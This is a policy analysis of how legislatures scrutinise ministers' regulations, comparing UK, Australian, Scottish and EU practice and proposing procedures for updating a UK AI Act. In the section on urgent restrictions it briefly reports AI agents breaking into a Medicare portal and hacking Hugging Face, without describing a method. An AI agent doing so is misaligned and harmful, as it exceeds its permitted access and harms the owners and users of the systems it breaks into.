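| Measure | Where and when | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
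| Instruments that either house rejected | UK, about 65 years to the mid-2010s | Fewer than 20 of roughly 170,000 (about 0.01%) |
| Instruments on which the scrutiny committee gave notice of disallowance | Australia, 2024 | 9 of 1,279 that the Senate could disallow (0.7%) |
| Instruments exempt from disallowance | Australia, 2024 | 221 of 1,500 (15%) |
| Promises to amend or revoke the rule itself | Australia, 2024 | 7 of 93 promises to the committee (8%) |
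| Government instruments with no parliamentary procedure | Scotland, May 2025 to April 2026 | 46 of 260 (18%) |

The UK figure is a long-standing estimate. When researchers compiled it, the Commons had not rejected an instrument since 1979. The Australian figures come from the annual report of the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation. The committee withdrew all nine notices, withdrawing the last, on vaping rules, in 2025. The count excludes notices from individual senators, which sometimes succeed. In November 2014, for example, the Senate disallowed regulations that had relaxed the rules for financial advisers.

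Canada's joint committee does not appear to publish yearly tables like these. To calculate a Canadian rate, a researcher would have to divide the number of the committee's revocation reports by the number of regulations it reviewed, and decide whether to count resolutions adopted by default.

#### Three ways to read a low rejection rate

Legislatures everywhere rarely reject ministers' rules, for at least three possible reasons: the rules may be good, ministers may have made concessions earlier, or scrutiny may be weak. All three explanations are partly true, but some matter more than others.

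Most regulations probably deserve to pass. Many are trivial, like the air navigation rules that close a patch of sky for a few hours. The UK's legal committee does not examine these, and departments made at least 300 between October 2024 and April 2026. Counting them would make the rejection rate look even lower without showing anything about the important regulations. The committee found nothing to report in about nine out of ten of the instruments it did examine, though it does not consider policy.

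The case for earlier concessions is strongest in Australia, where the threat of disallowance gives ministers a reason to answer letters. The committee obtained 93 promises in 2024, up from 81 the year before, and departments had kept 70% of the new ones by December, compared with 48% in 2023. But almost all the promises concerned explanatory statements, and none was to amend an Act. UK ministers also agree to improve explanations more readily than to change the text of legislation. After two years of criticism from the Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, the government agreed to tell ministers that good explanatory documents are "vital in facilitating parliamentary scrutiny" and to set up a short-term steering group, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government undertakes to provide better explanations of proposed laws*. Better explanations help members to object, but they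 are poor evidence that objections change the rules.

The view that scrutiny is weak has more direct support. The Hansard Society found no sensible correlation between the importance of a UK instrument and the rigour of the procedure that applies to it. It also found that the Commons lacks expert support and that the government tightly controls the agenda. *Peers raise concerns over Government curbing of parliamentary scrutiny*, in Local Government Lawyer, reports that the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee complained of practices in the 2021–22 session that limited what Parliament could do. Both bodies want stronger scrutiny, but they also describe rules that anyone can check, such as the bar on amending regulations.

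Both houses approved the protest regulations even though the Lords had rejected the same policy a few months before. If low rejection rates mostly reflected good rules, we would expect the few controversial regulations, such as these, to face a real risk of defeat. This is only one case, and peers are generally reluctant to defeat regulations, but the quality of the rules does not easily explain the approval.

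#### Decisions that the counts miss

A rejection rate gives every instrument the same weight, whether it corrects a fee or makes a major policy change. The Illegal Migration Act 2023 barred people who had entered the UK illegally from obtaining lawful immigration status. In 2024 the government changed the starting date of that ban, using a power to make consequential amendments. This in effect lifted the ban on considering claims from a large group of asylum seekers. Many people will have welcomed the result, but it was much more than a consequential amendment.

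Some decisions do not appear in the statistics. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* describes a power that lets the Home Secretary change how the immigration rules apply, with effects similar to formally changing them. Parliament has no oversight of these "concessions", and the government did not have to tell it about them. By 26 October 2026 the Home Office had agreed to notify Parliament in future, but the committee still called scrutiny "unsatisfactory", according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions*. An AI law that let a regulator or minister waive a duty by letter would create the same gap in the statistics and in parliamentary oversight.

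The Australian share of exempt instruments is a better indicator, because it measures decisions that senators cannot cancel. It was 15% in both 2023 and 2024. The committee accepted more than half of the 221 exemptions in 2024, but thought that 97 of them (44%, up from 39%) fell short of its expectations. Scotland's 18% is not directly comparable, because an instrument there can have no procedure simply for doing something minor, such as bringing part of an Act into force.

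Debate time is also a poor measure of peers' concern about regulations, because it depends on house rules. In April 2026 peers discussed a trial of time limits on debates about regulations, to run until spring 2027. One peer, quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026), recalled that the debate on banning the group Palestine Action had taken three or four hours, and feared that the limits could shut down debate on important issues. Shorter debates during the trial would not show that peers had become more content with the regulations.

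### When the committee changes and the rules do not

Committee findings can rise or fall because the committee has changed its own practice. In Australia, the committee's staff complained to agencies about poor explanatory material 103 times in 2023 and seven times in 2024. The committee said it had decided to raise the point only in the most serious cases, so the drop doesn't measure how much explanations improved. Complaints to agencies about consultation rose from 2% of the total to 31%, partly because new guidelines in July 2024 required departments to summarise the results of consultation.

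In 2024, 11% of the issues the committee raised with ministers were about matters that belonged in an Act, up from 7% in 2023. The committee called the increase an ongoing concern. This share is the closest Australian measure of ministers settling policy that Parliament should have settled. But the committee raised only 79 issues in 2024 and about 100 in 2023, so the number of these cases rose from roughly seven to nine, which could easily be chance.

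Publicity may change behaviour too. In the summer of 2025 the Scottish committee reported 28% of instruments in a single quarter and, for the first time, announced such a finding in the parliament's chamber. The convener also raised it with the First Minister. The rate returned to near its historical average in later quarters, but one spike isn't enough to tell whether the pressure worked or whether the first quarter was unusually bad and the next ones would have improved anyway.

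These figures are therefore best used in a debate about an AI bill to compare one committee's results over several years, after checking whether its guidelines changed. Comparisons between countries are much weaker evidence. The UK's legal committee reported about 10% of instruments and the Australian committee had substantive technical concerns about 11%, but they apply different tests, so the similarity is a coincidence.

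### Powers that ministers leave unused

Some evidence suggests that ministers do not always use the powers they take as fully as they could, though the counts so far might suggest otherwise. A 2023 Act gave UK ministers wide powers to revoke or replace laws inherited from the EU, and many critics expected them to rewrite large parts of those laws without Parliament. Eccles and Chen count only 29 uses of one such power before it expired on 23 June 2026. Of the 6,925 inherited laws on the government's list, 4,351, or 63%, were still marked as unchanged.

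Ministers' limited use of the power is a good reason to doubt predictions that they will use every power to its limit, but a weaker reason to grant wide powers. If ministers needed so little of the power, Parliament could have given them less. The 29 uses may also represent a fair amount of change, since a single set of regulations can alter dozens of laws.

Ministers also leave whole provisions of Acts out of force, and they have a legal duty to keep under review whether to bring them into force. In March 2026 a peer asked what the Department for Business and Trade had done to meet this duty in the past year. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026), began by describing the department's yearly contact with select committees about reviewing legislation after it has passed, which is a different exercise.

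Late regulations are just as hard to count. The UK's legal committee reported unjustifiable delay only three times in 1,324 instruments, but that ground covers delay in publishing or laying regulations that a minister has already made. It does not cover regulations that a minister should have made but hasn't, because the committee's job is to examine existing instruments.

On some definitions, overreach includes inaction, since a minister who never makes the regulations can in effect cancel a duty that Parliament voted for. Canada's anti-spam law, with its unused right to sue, is an example. More often, the cause of inaction is probably ordinary delay or a department's other priorities. Counting wide powers or rejected regulations will not distinguish these cases. The simplest measure would be the time between an Act's passage and the first regulations under each power, which anyone could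 compile from public records.

### How much of the evidence concerns AI

Very little of the evidence shows executive overreach. In 2024 the Australian committee raised concerns about automated decisions twice, over the biosecurity and visa instruments, after raising none in 2023. The committee reported that this made up about 12% of the issues it raised with ministers in that category, but 2 cases out of 17 are too few to show a trend. The true number of instruments that involve automation may be higher, because the committee says such systems can be difficult to detect from an instrument and it relies on agencies and ministers to be open about them. It was also considering whether its existing principles were adequate for AI and automated decisions, or whether it needed to hold an inquiry.

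UK statistics may understate the problem with AI powers. Ministers added the clauses on chatbots and AI agents after the Lords delegated powers committee had reported on both bills, so any count of the committee's adverse findings will probably omit two of the widest AI powers that ministers have sought.

Ministers can ask the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee for its views on powers in government amendments before proposing them. The education minister, Baroness Smith, did so when she replied to the committee about the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill.

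Supplementary memorandums are a rough way to spot bills that keep growing. The Scottish Government must send the Scottish Parliament a memorandum when a UK bill affects devolved matters, and a supplementary one if the bill changes. In the year to April 2026, the Scottish committee examined 30 memorandums on 21 UK bills. Five were on the Crime and Policing Bill, which became the Act with the chatbot power. Not all the changes to that bill involved AI, or even new powers, but a bill that needs four supplementary memorandums has changed a lot since the committees first read it.

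The Hansard Society's 2026 podcast episode *Who Controls UK Immigration Law?* linked AI to the wider pattern, using the AI amendments to that bill as an example of rushed law-making and executive overreach. This is an informed judgement about one bill. It doesn't show whether ministers ask for wider powers over AI than over, say, farming or welfare, and no figures seem to settle that.

The evidence specific to AI consists of a few cases of wide powers, some not yet used, and almost no regulations to test in court. The general evidence is still relevant because AI regulations will pass through the same committees and votes as other regulations. AI might turn out differently, though. Large AI companies can afford lawyers, and AI gets more press attention than pharmacy rules, so members may look harder at a bad AI regulation than at most others. On the other hand, ministers can plead urgency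 more convincingly for AI, and in the UK the urgent procedures give members the least time.

The government's progress report on the chatbot regulations, due by 31 December 2026, should provide the first scheduled evidence of how UK ministers use a major AI power.

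## Keeping AI rules both current and checked

The UK's existing procedures mostly let Parliament choose between a quick rule that members barely examine and a slow one that they examine a little better. Several reformers have tried to improve on that choice, and the EU has had a different system under its AI Act since August 2024. Four tests help to compare the designs:

- how soon a new rule takes effect
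- how easily somebody can correct a bad one
- how well members examine it
- how sure companies and the public can be about what the law will require next year

No single design does well on all four, but an AI Act can use different designs for different rules.

### Rules that lapse, and a committee that sorts them

The fastest option is a temporary rule that lapses unless Parliament approves it. The UK's made affirmative procedure works this way, but members have to vote within weeks, before anyone knows what the rule has achieved. If an approved rule lasted only six months and then needed another vote, members could ask how many companies it had affected and whether it had prevented any harm. By then, though, companies would have spent money on compliance, and members might keep a weak rule because dropping it would look careless.

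Most regulations need much less attention than this. Each session the Commons sets up hundreds of committees to debate individual sets of regulations, and the chair of the Hansard Society complained in PoliticsHome that they waste MPs' and ministers' time. Some important regulations get no Commons debate at all. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) gives two examples, on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland and on the Scottish Gender Recognition Reform Bill. Part of the trouble is that the parent Act normally fixes the procedure, sometimes years before anybody knows what the regulations will contain.

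The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) recommends that ministers lay nearly all regulations in draft and that a joint committee of MPs and peers sort them. Ministers could make the uncontroversial majority into law at once. The rest would go to permanent Commons committees, which could question ministers, officials and outside experts before a vote. A new parliamentary office would brief members on every set of regulations, and the sorting committee could delay approval if a department failed to supply the necessary documents.

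Sorting suits AI because it is hard to predict which regulations will matter when a bill passes. A change to a compute threshold might be routine, or it might exempt half the industry. But the committee's decision has to bind ministers. When Parliament created a sifting committee for Brexit regulations in 2018, ministers could still reject its advice, and a Hansard Society post, *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs*, called the process "toothless". The society had wanted a debate and a vote on any regulations the committee referred to the House, as it explained in *A parliamentary scrutiny solution for the EU Withdrawal Bill*.

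A committee with a government majority might also approve awkward regulations with little scrutiny. The 2023 proposals would partly guard against this. Any member could seek a debate on revoking a rule within 30 sitting days of ministers making it, unless the Commons Chamber had already debated and approved it.

### Asking for changes before approval

Under the Hansard Society's plan, the member who liked the strict minister's testing rule but wanted the list of high-risk systems to cover welfare claims could propose an amendment to the approval motion. The Commons would then approve the regulations on condition that the minister added welfare systems. Members would describe the change they wanted and leave the drafting to officials, because the society saw practical difficulties in letting members rewrite the text themselves.

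A "think again" motion would let peers delay their decision and send their concerns to the Commons, which would have to debate and answer them. At present, peers who object must choose between a motion of regret, which changes nothing, and voting the regulations down, which they are reluctant to do.

A government with a solid majority would defeat most conditions in the Commons. Still, the minister would have to explain in public why welfare claims were not on the list, and could easily add them while the text was a draft. However, a late change can affect people who have not been consulted. Adding welfare systems might put new duties on local councils that had seen no reason to comment on a draft about banks and employers, so the minister would need to hold a short further consultation.

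The full reform would need a new Statutory Instruments Act. In its 2025 evidence, however, the Hansard Society suggested that, in the short term, individual bills could state that their own procedure applies despite the existing Act. Parliament could therefore use an AI bill to try out conditional approval on that bill's regulations, although both houses would have to change their rules to set up the committees.

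### Regulators, standing committees and scheduled reviews

Parliament could instead let an expert regulator write the rules while keeping a veto for itself, much as it has done with the Information Commissioner's AI code. A regulator can revise its rules often and knows more about testing models than most members of Parliament. But it has less claim to decide who should bear a duty, because voters cannot remove it.

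A regulator can also be short of staff. At least 13 UK regulators have a remit that touches AI, and none specialises in it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough. If Parliament gave rule-making powers to an understaffed regulator, the rules would probably be late.

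Another option is a standing committee that follows AI law from the bill to the regulations and their results. Its members would not have to relearn technical concepts, such as compute thresholds, each time the rules changed. But ministers can ignore a committee that only advises. The Joint Committee on Human Rights gave the government two months to answer its September report on AI, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed with no commitments. An AI Act could give a specialist committee some leverage by preventing a vote on important regulations until the committee had reported and the minister had replied. A time limit would stop the committee from blocking regulations indefinitely.

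A scheduled review of the whole Act is the slowest way to fix a rule, but companies know years ahead when the law might change. The ratings in the table are rough and assume that the people involved meet their deadlines.

| Design | Time to first effect | Correcting a bad rule | Quality of scrutiny | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that lapses unless approved | Immediate | Happens by default | Late, but with some evidence | Poor until the vote |
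| Committee that sorts regulations | Weeks for minor rules, months for others | Easy while the text is a draft | Concentrated on important rules | Good |
| Conditional approval | Months | Members can seek a single change | Strong on policy | Fair, as the text may change late |
| Regulator's rules, with a veto | Weeks or months | The regulator can revise them often | Strong on technical points, weaker on policy | Depends on how often it revises them |
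| Standing specialist committee | Adds some weeks | Depends on the minister's reply | Strong, if it has staff | Little effect |
| Scheduled review of the Act | Years | Slow | Thorough but infrequent | Best |

### The EU's delegated acts

The EU's AI Act is much less of a framework statute than Canada's AIDA was. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, wrote the main duties, the bans and the maximum fines into the law. They let the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend or supplement "non-essential" parts through rules called delegated acts. *Companion legislation*, a guide by the Austrian communications regulator RTR, lists these powers, which include changing the list of high-risk uses, the compute threshold for general-purpose models and the contents of technical documents. The Commission cannot change the bans or the maximum fines through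 delegated acts.

The Act controls these powers in four ways.

The Commission can add a high-risk use only in areas the Act already names, such as employment and education, and only if the use is at least as risky as those on the list. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection does not fall. A court can enforce these conditions.

The original powers last for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on them at least nine months before that period ends. The powers then continue for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the first period, which means by about the end of April 2029.

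After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. The bar is high for the Parliament, which needs a majority of all its members, including those absent (361 of 720). The period can end early if both say they will not object.

**Revocation.** Either institution can take a power back at any time, although delegated acts already in force survive.

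The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept all of this and added two powers. One lets the Commission update a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. The other is more significant because it lets the Commission relax duties. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements for AI in products where existing EU product law protects people at least as well, provided that overall protection does not fall. It must adopt these rules by 2 August 2027. The UK's power over chatbots has no requirement to maintain overall protection and no deadline for making regulations.

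#### What the Commission has done with the powers

The Commission had not used any of the powers when RTR compiled its undated list, some time before the July amendments. Any delegated acts adopted since then would appear in the EU's Official Journal.

The compute threshold shows how that can matter. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the Commission is supposed to update the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations as technology changes. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the number reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission had not simply neglected the threshold, since an internal note from February listed reviewing it among the year's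 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for classing a model as a systemic risk.

The threshold only creates a presumption, which limits the harm. The Commission can also designate an individual model below it, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

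The scheduled reviews have been late too. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The first review was due in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*), but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out about nine months late, on 20 May 2026. In it, the Commission proposed no immediate change to the high-risk list and said it was too early to judge the bans. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, was struck that the Commission proposed to monitor self-help therapy chatbots although some had been linked to deaths in Europe. A delegated act might not have been able to cover these chatbots anyway, since they don't clearly fit any of the Act's high-risk areas.

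The review identified a possible gap for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Parliament and the Council closed it by adding a ban to the Omnibus, which the Commission could not have done by delegated act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The amending law took about eight months from proposal in November 2025 to publication on 24 July 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* calls swift.

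Moving quickly reduced scrutiny. A lawyer at Bird & Bird told Euronews (2025) that the process bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. Data protection authorities and other official bodies did give opinions on the text, but that is a weaker check. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, wanted more ambitious changes and thought that Brussels had mostly just gained time.

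It is too early to say how well the objection period works, because the Commission had not given the Parliament and the Council any measures to object to. The EU's experience suggests that controls on a power do little to ensure that it is used. The legislators also made the largest changes so far, which weakens the argument that only delegated powers can keep an AI law up to date. A UK bill might move even faster when the parties agree, but a government without a majority could take much longer to pass one.

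### Three rules and three procedures

Suppose the UK passes an AI Act that covers AI agents, the developers of very capable models, and the use of AI in hiring and lending. Ministers or a regulator will need to change it in different circumstances, and no single procedure would work well for all the changes.

#### An urgent restriction after an incident

In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into an Australian Medicare portal and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened and what they have changed since. If one company caused an incident, ministers should send that company an order. A general rule makes sense if other developers could have the same kind of incident, perhaps because they all test agents inside the same faulty software.

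In that case the minister might ban testing such agents with live internet access until each developer had fixed the fault. The rule should take effect when signed, because a three-month objection period like the EU's would be far too slow. The minister should publish the reasons the same day and make a statement to Parliament. The Hansard Society's urgent procedure has similar conditions, and if Parliament is in recess, the Speaker of each house would decide whether to recall it.

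The rule should lapse after 28 days unless both houses approve it. Recess days would not count, so the Act should also set an absolute limit of 60 calendar days. If a minister signed a rule on 22 July 2027 and both houses returned on 6 September, the rule could otherwise stay in force without a vote until early October. The 60-day limit would end it on 20 September. An approved rule should last six months at most, and ministers should have to use the ordinary procedure to make it permanent.

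Developers would bear most of the burden. Some would have to stop work overnight, perhaps on agents with no fault, and could lose up to 60 days if the minister was wrong. Members would also cast the first vote with poor information because companies would still be investigating. The six-month limit gives members a second vote when they know more.

#### A routine update of a threshold

The regulator should update the compute threshold because it has the test results. Once a year, say on 1 June, it would publish the new number with its calculations. A sorting committee would then have ten sitting days to send the change to a debate and vote. If it did not, the number would apply from 1 October, which gives companies four months to prepare and a fixed date to plan around.

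The regulator should have to publish and explain a decision every year, even if it leaves the number unchanged. This is meant to avoid a problem in the EU, where companies could not tell whether or when the Commission would act.

The Act should also limit how far the threshold can move without a vote in Parliament. If the limit were threefold a year, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, which would exempt most developers, would take at least five annual changes. The exact limit is debatable, and technical progress may sometimes justify a bigger change, which Parliament could approve.

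The drawback is that the number may be wrong for most of a year. Developers of harmless models would do needless paperwork, or a dangerous model would escape the rules because its developer had found a cheaper way to train it. The regulator could deal with the second problem if it could designate individual models, as the Commission can.

#### An extension to a new sector

Suppose the minister wants to extend the duties from hiring and lending to housing, including software that screens tenants. Because this decides who has to obey the law, it needs the fullest scrutiny. The minister should lay a draft with the evidence about housing, and a specialist committee should have up to 60 days to take evidence from landlords, tenants and software companies. MPs could then attach conditions to their approval, and peers could ask them to think again. Landlords should have six months to prepare after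 the final vote.

The Act should state criteria for new sectors, as the EU's does for new uses, and Parliament should insist on a bill to cover anything that does not meet them. The EU goes further and requires new legislation to add any new area to its high-risk list. This is reasonable for a legislature that can amend its Act in eight months, but the same rule could leave tenants waiting for years in the UK, where the government has promised AI legislation since 2024 without introducing a general bill.

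Even the recommended procedure would take about four and a half months before the final votes, judging by the existing enhanced affirmative procedure, and landlords would then have their six months. For nearly a year, tenants whom the software wrongly rejected would have only existing law to protect them. Debates on conditions would also take up Commons time that ministers would rather use for bills.

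| Rule | Who makes it | When it takes effect | Parliament's role | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent restriction | Minister | At once | Approves it within 28 days and again if ministers want to keep it after six months | Companies may stop harmless work |
| Threshold update | Regulator | A fixed date each year, four months after publication | Can demand a vote within ten sitting days | The number may be wrong for months |
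| New sector | Minister | About ten months after the draft | Committee inquiry, then votes with conditions | People wait longer for protection |

### Expiry dates and uncertainty

Companies have good reason to dislike expiry dates, because a developer that must stop live tests for six months cannot tell whether to redesign its laboratory or wait for the rule to expire. Ministers may also leave renewals until the last moment and then tell members to vote quickly or lose the rule. The exit date put members under similar time pressure over the Brexit regulations of October 2019.

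The Act could require ministers to lay any renewal two months before the rule expires, together with a report on its effects, but it could do little about a minister who missed the date. If the rule then lapsed, the public would lose protection because of a department's mistake, but if it continued, the deadline would have little force. The EU lets its delegated powers continue by default. That seems acceptable for a power that legislators have already debated, but less so for an urgent rule that started without a vote. Expiry dates are therefore best reserved for such urgent rules, while thresholds and sector extensions can stay in force until somebody changes them.

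Rules without expiry dates can be uncertain too. From 2024, the EU's law set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk AI. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, mainly because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers have kept up to date, records that two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, which left them worse off than those that had gambled on a delay.

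### Staff and time

Committees already struggle to find expert help, particularly in the Commons. The Hansard Society's proposed parliamentary office would pool the staff who now serve separate committees, but pooling lawyers would not give Parliament anyone who can check a regulator's training compute calculations. Parliament would have to hire a few such people, and AI companies would pay them far more.

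The EU has a partial answer that takes fewer resources. When the Commission prepares a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as national experts, and can send their own experts to the Commission's expert meetings. UK committee staff could sit in on the technical groups that advise a regulator. Before a draft reached committee members, staff would then know which points the experts had disputed. This would take some staff time.

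Time may be harder to find than staff. On 5 October 2026 a Labour peer, Lord Nagaraju, asked whether the Lords' procedures could keep up with AI and whether the committee in charge of them would pilot a regular question slot on the subject. The Senior Deputy Speaker, Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, replied on 14 October that the committee had no plans to do so, according to UK Parliament's record of written questions and answers. He pointed to existing routes, including topical and written questions, Private Notice Questions (urgent questions), and regular government statements.

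The refusal is defensible because a regular slot would let peers question a minister about AI in general but not change or delay regulations. However, most existing routes depend on a peer noticing a problem and winning time to raise it. Five days after the answer, the government tabled its clause on AI agents, and peers had a week to deal with it. An AI Act that requires committee reports and votes at set points would guarantee some attention without a new question slot.

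Lord Ponsonby added that the procedure committee was always open to proposals from peers. They might have a better chance with a proposal for a half-day debate each session on whichever AI regulations the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee has drawn to the House's special attention. The debate would take little time, and its subjects would come from a committee that had already read the regulations.
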